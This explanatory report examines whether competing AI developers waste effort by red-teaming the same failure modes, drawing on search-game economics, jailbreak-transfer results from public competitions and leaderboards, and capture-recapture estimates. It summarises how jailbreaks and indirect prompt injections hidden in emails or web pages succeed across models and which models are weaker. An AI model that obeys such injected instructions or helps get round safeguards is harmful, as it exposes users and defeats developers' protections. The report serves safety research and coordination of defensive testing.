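# Duplicated Red-Teaming by Competing AI Developers: Can Separate Searches Reach the Best Allocation of Effort?

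## What does it mean for AI developers to duplicate each other's red-teaming?

Red-teaming means testing an AI model to find ways it can fail or be made to do harm. The name comes from military war games, in which American planners set "blue teams" against enemy "red teams". Computer security specialists borrowed it for exercises in which skilled testers try to break into a system on its owner's behalf, and AI developers adopted it from them. The term fits AI loosely. At a December 2024 workshop on AI testing held by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, participants mostly agreed that red-teaming means testing a model as an adversary would, but acknowledged that the field had no best practices for doing so (CSET, 2025). *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the definition in a 2023 US executive order: "a structured testing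 effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

A red team looks for failure modes, which are kinds of input or situations in which a model behaves in a harmful or unintended way. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request in ordinary conversation but grant it in the middle of a long automated task. Failing to find any failure modes does not prove that there are none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that bugs often escape detection, especially when testers have limited access or resources. Nobody can try every input to a general-purpose model, so a red team has to choose where to look.

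Several companies choose where to focus their red-teaming at the same time, and their models are similar. If those models share failure modes, two red teams may spend months on the same weakness while nobody examines another that either team could have found.

### Who does the testing

*What is red teaming?*, a 2023 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes exercises at four companies. Microsoft had more than 50 of its own staff, including lawyers and security engineers, test its Bing chatbot in weekly rounds. OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals to test GPT-4. Google DeepMind used one language model to write questions for another and collected about 500,000 that drew offensive replies. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, who tried to get dangerous biological help from its model.

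Automated testing has grown much since then. In the system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety document that a developer publishes alongside a model), OpenAI reported using over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for ways around the model's safeguards. That is roughly 80 AI chips running continuously for a year. If a rival uses as much and searches in the same places, a large amount of computing is duplicated. Some of the attackers are now AI models that the developer trains for this purpose and does not release. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes one that was tested against GPT-5.1 in a copy of an earlier contest and succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

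People still do much of the red-teaming. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, lists internal and external testers as well as automated ones. Anthropic also had both internal and external testers attack the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The mix looks similar in China, where Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed company engineers, outsourced testers, employees of independent testing firms and university researchers for *Organization Matters* (2025).

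AI developers disclose much less red-teaming than they do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that they condense their findings into system cards. They have reasons to withhold the details, including to protect proprietary data and their reputations, and to avoid instructing attackers. Six large developers exchange some findings under an agreement, but its scope is deliberately narrow, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Developers test each other's models even more rarely. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal tests on the other's public models, an exercise that *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) described as "first-of-its-kind". A developer therefore usually decides where to search with little knowledge of where its rivals have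 already searched.

### A vocabulary from the economics of search

Economists and mathematicians have studied this sort of problem for decades, though not with AI in mind. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) lists Koopman's 1957 work on optimal search and Nelson's 1961 work on parallel research and development among the precedents. The closest model to separate red teams is in *Social Welfare in Search Games with Asymmetric Information* (Bavly, Heller and Schreiber, 2022). Several players look for one prize in a finite set of places. Each player knows something about where the prize is but does not tell the others.

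In such a model, a *location* is one place where the prize may lie. In red-teaming, the prize is a hidden flaw, and a location is a family of tests or an area of risk. A *private signal* is information about where the flaw lies that only one searcher has. Developers get these signals from their own history. For instance, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked it against attacks discovered in earlier periods of testing, and a rival has no such record unless OpenAI shares it.

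*Search duplication* occurs when two or more searchers examine the same location. In the model of Bavly and colleagues, each searcher may receive a smaller reward for a shared find than for a sole find, but society gains the same amount whether one or two searchers make the discovery. The *social payoff* is the expected value to society of what the searchers find, whoever finds it.

The *first-best* is the highest social payoff that any set of search plans can achieve when each searcher acts only on its own private signal. This standard is less demanding than it may sound, because it doesn't require searchers to know what only their rivals know. An *equilibrium* is a set of search plans in which no searcher would gain by changing its own plan alone. An equilibrium can fall short of the first-best, because each searcher may be doing the best it can given the others' plans even when a different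 set of plans would give a higher social payoff.

Bavly and colleagues discuss research races between firms, innovation contests and scientific research, but not AI developers. Their real-life example is the race to develop a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020, when companies had different private information about the most promising route. Their theorems concern players who all search at the same time, and only once, for a single prize. In red-teaming, a model can have many flaws, and testing goes on in rounds. OpenAI, for example, undertook to keep automated red-teaming running throughout the deployment of GPT-5.6. A company that finds a flaw also repairs its own model, and that repair alone does not help any other company's model. Applying the theorems to AI developers is therefore an inference, and whether it holds depends on how the developers' models fail and what the developers gain from finding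 those failures.

### Four families of tests

A small example shows what can be lost through duplication. Suppose two developers' models share one flaw, which lies in one of four equally likely families of tests. Each developer has time to examine one family before release. A developer that examines the right family is certain to find the flaw, and if either developer finds it, it gets fixed in both models. Neither developer has private information about which family is the right one.

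If each developer picks a family at random, each misses the flaw with probability 3/4. Both miss it with probability (3/4)² = 9/16, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (3/4)² = 7/16 = 0.4375.

If they instead divide the families between them, they cover two of the four and find the flaw with probability 0.5. This is the first-best, meaning that no plan can do better, because two searches cannot cover more than two families.

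The missing 0.0625 comes entirely from collisions. One time in four, the developers choose the same family, which lowers their chance of finding the flaw from 1/2 to 1/4. The average loss from choosing at random is therefore 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, an eighth of the best chance they could have achieved. The loss would be much larger if both developers reasoned their way to the same family every time, because their chance of finding the flaw would then be only 0.25.

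The waste grows somewhat as boxes and searchers are added. Nakajima considers a larger case in which one target is hidden in sixteen boxes and eight searchers open one box each. If they choose at random, they succeed with probability 1 − (15/16)⁸ = 0.403. If they divide the boxes among themselves, they succeed half the time, so random choice loses about a fifth of the attainable value. As boxes and searchers increase in the same proportion, the chance of success under random choice falls towards 0.393. Random choice among equally likely places therefore wastes a bounded amount. Larger losses occur only if something makes the searchers crowd together, such as a shared belief that one place is much more likely than the others.

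### Overlap, waste and self-interest

The worry that AI developers duplicate each other's work involves three questions: whether the searches overlap, whether the overlap is wasteful, and whether self-interest would remove it. People who have this worry tend to conflate the questions, but an answer to one does not settle the others.

Whether the searches overlap depends on how finely one divides the risks, but they certainly overlap in broad areas. The 41 experts whom OpenAI recruited for GPT-4 included specialists in biological risk, and Anthropic's biosecurity experts were testing its own model in 2023. OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft even tested the same model. OpenAI began recruiting outsiders to examine GPT-4 in August 2022, and Microsoft had more than 20 of its own specialists test the raw model after learning of it that October.

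A tally of the risk areas that appear in two companies' system cards could overstate how much their tests overlap. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 works on red-teaming and compared the instructions given to testers. Some instructions name a whole domain, such as physical harm, some name a part of it, such as loss of life, and some name a single specific danger. The paper concludes that two exercises that nominally test the same system for the same class of harm may have almost nothing in common in their instructions. These differences also affect results. In 22,500 simulated attacks on five models with publicly available weights, attacks succeeded more often when the instructions described the risk very broadly or very narrowly than when they fell in between.

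Whether an overlap is wasteful depends on what the second search adds. In the four-family example it adds nothing, but only because the example assumes that a search never misses and that a find by one developer protects both. Real red teams miss things, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges, and a second team may catch what the first overlooked. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) goes further and argues that stress tests by several teams should be the default in alignment research, because a false sense of security could be catastrophic.

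If we drop the other assumption, so that each developer repairs only its own model and tells nobody what it finds, duplication does not reduce the expected number of repaired models. Each developer has a 1/4 chance of finding the flaw whichever family it picks, so the expected number is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 whether the two developers divide the families or search the same one. If they share every find, dividing the families repairs one model on average (a 0.5 chance of repairing both), while searching the same family repairs only 0.5. Duplication lowers the expected number only when developers share, because only then could the second developer have relied on the first and searched elsewhere. This case is invented, but it suggests that one cannot judge the waste in separate red-teaming without knowing how widely developers share their findings.

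In the four-family example, self-interested developers have reason to search different families without being told to. Suppose a sole finder earns a reward of 1 and joint finders split it. A developer that searches the same family as its rival can expect 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, while one that switches to a family its rival is not searching can expect 1/4. Any arrangement in which they search different families is therefore an equilibrium, although developers that cannot see each other's plans may have trouble reaching one.

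Unequal odds can reverse this. Bavly and colleagues give an example in which a prize is in one of two locations, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Let *r* be the share of the full reward that each player keeps when both find the prize. Joining a rival in the more likely location is worth 2/3 × *r*, and searching the other location alone is worth 1/3. If *r* exceeds one half, both players search the more likely location, and neither gains by switching. They find the prize two times in three, but would find it every time if they split up.

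It is hard to say how large *r* is for an AI developer, and a theorem about prizes can't settle it. If the main reward is credit for a discovery, a developer that comes second or shares the credit could lose much of that reward. If the main reward is a safer product, a company that fixes its own model gets nearly the full benefit whether or not a competitor has found the same flaw. That would put *r* close to one and give the red teams little incentive to search in different places.

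## Do different developers' models share the same hidden failures?

Two red teams can find the same flaw only if both their models have it. Researchers have good evidence on whether models share flaws, because anyone with access to several models can test whether an attack that works on one also works on the others. They know much less about whether developers' red teams find the same flaws, and the most comparable figures come from software security.

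### Attacks that work on more than one model

The largest public test with a published analysis ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, invited the public to attack 22 models in 44 simulated jobs for $171,800 in prizes. In each job the model worked as an agent, with rules to follow and tools to use, such as a medical records database. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, over 62,000 of which succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of misbehaviour the organisers had chosen.

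*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks from the successful ones and ran them on 19 models to test how well they worked on other models. A single attempt at each target behaviour succeeded for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, even though neither had been in the competition and none of the attacks had been designed for them.

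In the paper's heat map of success rates for each pair of models, attacks that beat the more robust models usually beat the weaker ones as well. Models from the same company, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, had similar weaknesses. Some attacks worked in new settings with hardly any changes. One reusable text succeeded on 45% to 58% of the behaviours for three of Google's Gemini models, and on 33% for both Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

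*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models by hiding instructions in material that an agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Of these, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL.

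How widely an attack worked also depended on which model it had first broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 succeeded more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus 4.5, where the rate was 1% to 5%. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5, though they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models.

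The overlap between two models therefore depends on which model's flaws are counted. If these results carry over to developers' own testing, a flaw that a developer finds in a very robust model probably exists in its rivals' models too, but most flaws that a rival finds in a weak model will be absent from the robust one. In *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on language models, the reviewers wrote attacks for one model and transferred them to another, and several kinds succeeded more often, on average, on the second model. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that transfer depends on how strong the attack is against the original model and on how similarly the two models represent the same text internally.

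The competition figures could overstate or understate how much the models' flaws overlap. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge may inflate the apparent transfer. But attacks often failed when the researchers reran them on the model they had broken, so an attack's failure on a second model is weak evidence that the second model lacks the flaw.

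The figures also don't show whether separate teams would have found the same attacks. The most versatile group in the 2026 competition consisted of 63 nearly identical attacks from one person, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This is good evidence that the nine models share a flaw, but no evidence that nine red teams would each have found it.

### Four models under the same attacks

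In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a leaderboard based on testing four developers' leading models against the same attacks. Its testers combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 following the choices of an experienced red-teamer. They used these to request harmful help in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it got harmful help with at least three quarters of the 72 requests in any one area.

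Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the random attacks, they found 63 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost an average of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one for Claude or GPT, if one exists.

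So none of these 1,500 attacks exposes a serious weakness common to all four models, but Grok and Gemini certainly share some weaknesses. Of the 500 attacks that the expert designed, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 were for Gemini. Those numbers add up to 616, so at least 116 attacks must have broken both models, though perhaps in different areas of risk.

Even that overlap might be due to chance. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the other, we would still expect about 385 × 231 / 500 = 178 attacks to break both. From the totals, we can tell only that the true number is between 116 and 231, so it could be above or below 178. Timm and colleagues did find that some techniques raised the success rate on both models in every area, while others helped only in some cases.

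The two models that withstood the attacks could also share flaws that these tests could not reveal. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. Such attacks are more expensive but can be particularly effective against robust models. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that every system tested had eventually been jailbroken, although the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

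FAR.AI tested whole products, and developers usually surround a model with filters and monitors, so two models may have the same underlying flaw while only one company's filters catch the attack. FAR.AI also says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences exist, some of which other developers already use. If so, a red team that finds these weaknesses in Grok or Gemini may be repeating work that a rival did a year earlier.

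### Broad similarity, different details

Models resemble each other in their ordinary mistakes too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even across different companies and designs. This is only indirect evidence about red-teaming, because the models were answering exam questions rather than responding to attacks, but it weakens the assumption that the leading models will fail differently just because different companies made them.

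The competitions and the leaderboard can't show why models share flaws, because commercial models differ in many ways at once. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) varied one thing at a time. They started with 75 small models, three from separate training runs on each of 25 datasets. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples between copies, producing 150 models. They then tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each on every model and compared which prompts worked on which models.

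| What the two models share | Correlation between the prompts that break them | Chance that a prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same initial training run | 0.984 | 75% |
| The same data, but separate training runs | 0.811 | 61% |
| Neither the data nor the training run | 0.779 | 59% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts break both models to the same relative degree. "Reliably" means at least nine times in ten. Most of the difference appears when only the training run changes, and using different data as well adds little. Even when the researchers repeated a training run with the same data in the same order and the same starting weights, the correlation only reached 0.844, because small variations in the hardware's calculations produce a different model.

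Pairs of models from different developers are most like the pairs in the bottom row, which still have much in common. Chang and colleagues point out that much of this similarity is expected, because all their models tend to refuse the plainest harmful requests and fail against the strongest techniques. When they removed these general effects, the gap between models from the same run and models from separate runs on the same data grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Of 91 techniques, the one that worked best on a model was also the best on a model from a new training run in only 27% of pairs.

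These models are far smaller than commercial ones and all received the same kind of safety training, so the percentages don't apply directly to Claude or GPT. Commercial developers use different safety training from one another, which could reduce the overlap. Still, the experiment suggests why people can reach opposite conclusions about shared flaws. Two models may be vulnerable to the same family of attacks but to different prompts within it.

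Broader safety tests also suggest that models share some weaknesses but differ in others. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios and found that adversarial inputs were a weakness in every model family. But *DeepSight* (2026) compared 14 models and found that eight of them came first on at least one safety measure, while none came first on more than two.

### How often do software testers find the same flaw?

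Software security researchers have studied how often people independently find a vulnerability that someone else has already found, which is similar to duplicated red-teaming. The comparison is loose because everyone who examines a given version of a web browser sees the same code, whereas each AI developer tests a different model.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) examines how often vulnerabilities are rediscovered in two browser projects, Chromium and Firefox. Its literature review gives a range of 1% to 9%, and cites an estimate by Finifter and colleagues that rediscovery is more common than earlier work had reported. The browser data help explain why such estimates vary. Testers rediscovered severe vulnerabilities more often than others, and the rate differed significantly between types. A sample with many severe flaws will therefore give a higher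 rate. A longer observation period will also raise the rate, because a second person has more time to find the same flaw.

Estimates of overlap can also differ because people use different denominators. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 12 are common to both. The shared flaws are 30% of the first team's flaws, 40% of the second team's, and 21% of the 58 distinct flaws found in total. Any of these percentages could correctly be called "the overlap".

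*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) gives newer figures for flaws found by AI, although it compares an AI model with a conventional tool, not with another AI model. The security company Snyk measured how many of the vulnerabilities reported by its own code scanner were also found by AI agents. Claude Opus 4.6 found all of them in ten of the 17 types, including code injection, none in four, and between 8% and 60% in the other three. Snyk's scanner supplied the list, so the study can't show which tool is better. The results show that an average can hide complete overlap on some types of flaw and none on others.

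### Estimating what both teams missed

Researchers can also use the overlap between two teams' findings to estimate how many flaws neither team has found. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. An ecologist catches and marks some fish, returns them to the lake, and later catches a second batch. If 40% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 40% of the fish in the lake.

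Now take the two teams above, and assume for the moment that they tested the same model. The first team had found 12 of the second team's 30 flaws, or 40%. If those 30 are a fair sample of all the flaws, then the first team's 40 flaws are about 40% of the total, which gives

40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The teams found 58 distinct flaws between them, so an estimated 42 remain unfound. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 shared finds. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total from 100 to 97, with a standard error of about 16.

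The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy for a given team to find. In practice some are much easier than others, and both teams tend to find the easy ones. This increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Suppose that there are really 140 flaws. Forty are easy, and each team has a 1/2 chance of finding each of them. The other 100 are hard, and the chance of finding each is 1/5 for the first team and 1/10 for the second. On average, we would then see:

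- The first team finds 20 easy flaws and 20 hard ones, making 40.
- The second team finds 20 easy flaws and 10 hard ones, making 30.
- The teams have 10 easy flaws and 2 hard ones in common, making 12.

These numbers match the original example, so the formula again gives 100. But 82 flaws now remain unfound, nearly twice the estimated 42, and most of them are hard to find. Software flaws do seem to vary this much in how hard they are to find. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) describes testers finding new vulnerabilities more and more slowly, and some only after a very long time. It also cites tests in which 4,000 crashes came from only 363 distinct bugs.

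The estimate is also wrong if the teams' searches are not independent. Teams that learn from the same public lists of attacks will have more finds in common, which makes the estimated total too low. Feffer and colleagues found that teams often have different instructions, which leaves them with fewer finds in common and makes the estimate too high. If two developers divided the risks between them, they might have no finds in common, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

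Despite these problems, researchers have begun using the method on AI systems. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for applying it to incomplete records of what AI agents did, and cites an application to security audits by language models. Competing developers would need an extra step because they test different models. Each would have to run its successful attacks on the other's model and keep only those that work on both. They could then compare the two reduced lists to estimate how many flaws the models share and how many of those neither team has found.

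Nobody outside the companies can currently check whether different developers' models share the same hidden failures, because no public dataset compares the developers' internal findings. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they compared the models, not the flaws their red teams had already found. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes attack success rates for recent models from several developers but keeps the test items private. In November 2026, for example, it put the chance of a single attack getting help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Those rates don't show whether the two models failed on the same attacks.

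Data from the 2026 competition come closer to what is needed, although the attacks came from outsiders. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on models with publicly available weights. Only the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, received all the attacks.

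## What is the best that separate searchers can do with what each knows?

Suppose several developers' models share a flaw, and each developer knows something about where it is that the others don't. What is their best chance of finding it if they never share that information? Bavly and colleagues answer the general form of this question in their model of players searching for a prize.

### The model

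The players start with the same view of how likely each location is to hold the prize (the common prior). Each then receives a private signal, and they all search at the same time. A player that searches the right location always finds the prize.

Player *i* has a *capacity* of Kᵢ, the most locations it can search. Searching has a private cost that is convex, meaning each extra location costs at least as much as the one before. A red team would have convex costs if it ran its first tests with its own staff and had to hire outsiders for the rest.

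A player that finds the prize alone receives a reward that can depend on the player and the location. The reward stays the same or falls as more players find the prize. In one version, each of *m* finders gets 1/*m* of the full reward, as if they drew lots for it. Society's gain can also vary with the location, but not with the number of finders.

In their main results, Bavly and colleagues don't subtract the players' costs from society's gain. They consider this reasonable when a discovery matters far more than the expense of searching, as with a vaccine. If society does count the costs, duplication reduces its gain. Suppose a prize worth 1 lies in the only possible location and each search costs 0.1. A second search then lowers society's gain from 0.9 to 0.8.

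### Information partitions

In the model, each player has an *information partition*, which divides the locations into groups called *cells*. The player learns only which of its cells contains the prize.

For example, a prize might be hidden in one of four locations, numbered 1 to 4. Player 1 learns whether it is in a low location (1 or 2) or a high one (3 or 4). Player 2 learns whether the location's number is odd or even. If the prize is in location 2, player 1 knows that it is in 1 or 2, and player 2 knows that it is in 2 or 4. Together they could identify the location, but neither can alone.

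A player's plan specifies where it will search for each signal it might receive. Suppose the prize is equally likely to be in any of the four locations and each player can search one. *Differentiation Games* (Bavly and Schreiber, 2016), an early draft of the same research, gives a pair of plans that always finds the prize. Player 1 searches location 1 if its signal is "low" and location 4 if it is "high". Player 2 searches location 3 if its signal is "odd" and location 2 if it is "even". Player 1 therefore finds any prize in 1 or 4, and player 2 finds any prize in 2 or 3.

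Each player still finds the prize half the time, as it would by picking either location in its cell. The plans work because one player succeeds exactly when the other fails. The draft also gives a worse pair of plans, in which player 1 searches location 1 or 3 and player 2 searches location 1 or 2. Each player again succeeds half the time, but both find a prize in location 1 and neither finds one in location 4, so their joint chance is 3/4.

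Bavly and Schreiber point out that some well-known hat puzzles have the same structure. In the smallest version, two people each wear a red or a blue hat and can see only the other person's. Both must guess their own colour at the same time, and they win if at least one is right. They always win if one guesses that the two hats match and the other guesses that they differ.

The two people have to agree on this beforehand, but neither has to reveal what they see. The same is true of the players in the search game, who know each other's partitions but not each other's signals. AI developers in this position would need to know what kind of information each rival has, but not what the rival has learned.

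### A standard that takes private information as given

Say that a set of plans *covers* a location if at least one player would search there when the prize is there. The social payoff of the plans is then

U = sum over covered locations *x* of p(*x*) × v(*x*),

where p(*x*) is the prior probability of location *x* and v(*x*) is what society gains from a prize found there. The first-best is the largest value of U that any set of plans can give when each plan depends only on that player's own signal.

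Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, use the same kind of benchmark for economies in which people hold different information. This isolates the losses that come from incentives. If we instead compared self-interested searchers with an all-knowing planner, we would blame self-interest for losses that even perfectly public-spirited searchers would suffer.

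Economists call such public-spirited searchers a team, which Radner defines as a group of decision-makers who have common interests but may act on different information. The first-best is the most the players could achieve if they were a team. More information can never lower it, since a player can always ignore what it has learned.

A planner who collects everyone's information can do better. In *Fair Information Sharing for Treasure Hunting* (Chen, Nissim and Waggoner, 2015), a pirate captain persuades rival pirates to sign a binding contract and hand over their private maps. The captain keeps only the places that appear on every map and divides them among the pirates. With the four locations above, only one place would remain. The pirates can dig day after day, so the main social benefit is less wasted digging. Bavly and colleagues assume that searchers cannot make such a contract.

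### Calculating the first-best

Checking every set of plans soon becomes impossible. Ten players who each have one search and ten cells of ten locations would have 10¹⁰⁰ sets of plans to choose from. *Regularized Stochastic Team Problems* (2020) notes that finding the best decision rule for teams in general is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Bavly and colleagues made the search game much easier to solve by working with the locations instead of the plans.

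They define an *outcome* as a list giving each location *x* a probability f(*x*) that the players cover it. They then prove that three sets of outcomes are the same:

- Outcomes that the players can produce by drawing a set of plans in a joint lottery.
- *Compatible* outcomes, which never require more searches in any group of locations than the players could make there.
- Outcomes produced by a *fractional allocation*, in which each player splits its capacity in each cell among the locations in that cell. A location's coverage is the sum of the fractions it receives, up to a maximum of 1.

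To test for compatibility, take any group of locations W. A player can make at most Kᵢ searches for each of its cells that overlaps W, so the outcome must satisfy

sum of f(*x*) over W ≤ sum over players of Kᵢ × (number of player *i*'s cells that overlap W).

An outcome is compatible if this holds for every group. Every lottery over plans meets this condition, because no set of plans can cover more locations in W than the number of searches the players can make there.

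It is less obvious that fractional allocations belong on the list, because adding up fractions ignores collisions. In the four-location example, each player could give half a search to each location in its cell. Every location would then receive 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which would mean certain discovery. But if the players tossed separate coins, both would miss a quarter of the time. The proof uses two older theorems to show that the players can always avoid this loss by coordinating their plans.

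The first is the max-flow min-cut theorem. We can picture water flowing through pipes from a source to each cell, from each cell to the locations in it, and from each location to a drain. The pipe into a cell can carry Kᵢ, the pipe from location *x* to the drain can carry f(*x*), and the pipes from cells to locations have no limit. By the theorem, the greatest possible flow equals the smallest total capacity of any set of pipes whose removal would cut the source off from the drain.

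We could stop the flow by blocking every drain pipe. If we instead left the drain pipes of some group W open, we would have to block the supply pipes to every cell that overlaps W. If the outcome is compatible, those supply pipes can carry at least as much as the drain pipes we left open, so we would block at least as much capacity as before. The water can therefore fill every drain pipe, and the amount flowing from each cell to each location gives a fractional allocation with the required coverage.

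The second theorem, Birkhoff–von Neumann, turns the fractions back into plans. Write the allocation as a grid with a row for each cell and a column for each location. (A player that can make several searches gets several rows per cell.) No row adds up to more than 1, and we can trim any column that does. By a small extension of the theorem, such a grid is always a weighted average of grids that contain only zeros and ones, with at most one 1 in any row or column. Each of those grids is a set of plans without collisions. In the four-location example, the even split is the average of two of them:

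| Signal | Even split | First set of plans | Second set of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: low | half each to 1 and 2 | search 1 | search 2 |
| Player 1: high | half each to 3 and 4 | search 4 | search 3 |
| Player 2: odd | half each to 1 and 3 | search 3 | search 1 |
| Player 2: even | half each to 2 and 4 | search 2 | search 4 |

The players don't need a lottery, because its payoff is an average over sets of plans, and at least one of those sets does as well as the average. The first-best is therefore the largest sum of f(*x*) × p(*x*) × v(*x*) that any fractional allocation can give. Finding it is a linear programme, and standard software solves even large linear programmes quickly.

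### A lower bound from the size of the cells

Often we can get a useful answer without solving anything. Let each player split its capacity evenly within each cell, and let Mᵢ be the number of locations in player *i*'s largest cell. Every location then receives at least Kᵢ/Mᵢ from player *i*, so the first-best is at least

min(1, sum of Kᵢ/Mᵢ)

times the prize's expected value to society. If the sum reaches 1, some set of plans is certain to find the prize. For example, ten developers that could each narrow a flaw down to ten families of tests, and could each examine one, would have a set of plans that covers every family. This holds however their information overlaps.

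The bound is exact when every location is worth the same and each player's cells are all the same size. It can be far too low when cells differ in size. Suppose there are four locations, and player 1 learns only whether the prize is in location 1, while player 2 learns only whether it is in location 4. Each player's largest cell has three locations, so the bound is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. But player 1 can search location 1 if the prize is there and location 2 otherwise, and player 2 can search location 4 if the prize is there and location 3 otherwise, so one of them always finds it.

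We can learn more from the even split than from the bound. The even split covers locations 1 and 4 fully and locations 2 and 3 by 2/3 each, for an average of 3⅓ locations. Some set of plans must cover at least that many, and each set covers a whole number of locations, so some set must cover all four.

Bavly and colleagues also give a case in which the compatibility test is easier to use than an allocation. Ten equally likely locations each have a different combination of four yes-or-no features, and each of four players knows one feature and can search once. Each player has two cells, so together they can cover at most eight locations. To show that they can always reach eight, we can give every location a coverage of 0.8, so that the ten together need exactly eight searches. A group of locations that misses *k* of the eight cells can receive 8 − *k* searches. Its members must agree on *k*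 features, so there are at most 2⁴⁻ᵏ of them. For *k* = 1, the group needs at most 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 searches and can receive 7, and for larger *k* the margin is larger. The outcome therefore passes the test whichever ten combinations the locations have.

### Three developers and eight families

The first-best can fall well short of what an all-knowing planner would achieve. Bavly and colleagues show this with an example they call "three coins", in which three coin tosses determine where the prize is and each of three players sees one of them.

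Suppose three developers' models share one flaw, which is equally likely to lie in any of eight families of tests. The families differ in three features: conversation or automated tasks, English or another language, and text or images. Each developer has learned one of these features of the flaw and has time to examine one family.

If the developers knew nothing and examined three different families, they would find the flaw with probability 3/8. Each developer knows one feature, which leaves it four families to choose from. If each picks one of its four at random, independently of the others, at least one finds the flaw with probability 1 − (3/4)³ = 37/64.

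They can do better by agreeing on plans in advance. Write the values of each feature as 0 and 1, and seat the developers in a circle. Each developer assumes that the next developer's feature has the same value as its own and that the remaining developer's feature has the opposite value. This gives the following searches, where 001 means that the first two features are 0 and the third is 1:

| | If its own feature is 0 | If its own feature is 1 |
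|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 001 | 110 |
| Developer 2 | 100 | 011 |
| Developer 3 | 010 | 101 |

The six searches are all different, so the developers miss the flaw only if it lies in 000 or 111. Their chance of finding it is 6/8 = 3/4. No plans can do better, because the developers have only six cells between them and can make only one search for each. If they pooled all three features, they would know where the flaw was, and a single developer could find it.

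| What the developers know and do | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|
| No information, three different families | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| One feature each, independent random choices | 37/64 ≈ 0.578 |
| One feature each, best possible plans | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| All three features pooled | 1 |

With one feature, each developer has a 1/4 chance of finding the flaw, whichever of its four families it picks, so the expected number of developers who find it is always 3/4. Nakajima shows that the chance of discovery equals this expected number minus the expected number of redundant finds. Random choices produce 11/64 redundant finds on average, and the best plans produce none.

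A bad plan can waste more effort than a random one. Suppose each developer assumes that the two features it doesn't know have the same value as the one it does. Each then searches either 000 or 111, and together they have only a 1/4 chance of finding the flaw. They would have a better chance if they ignored what they knew and divided the families among themselves.

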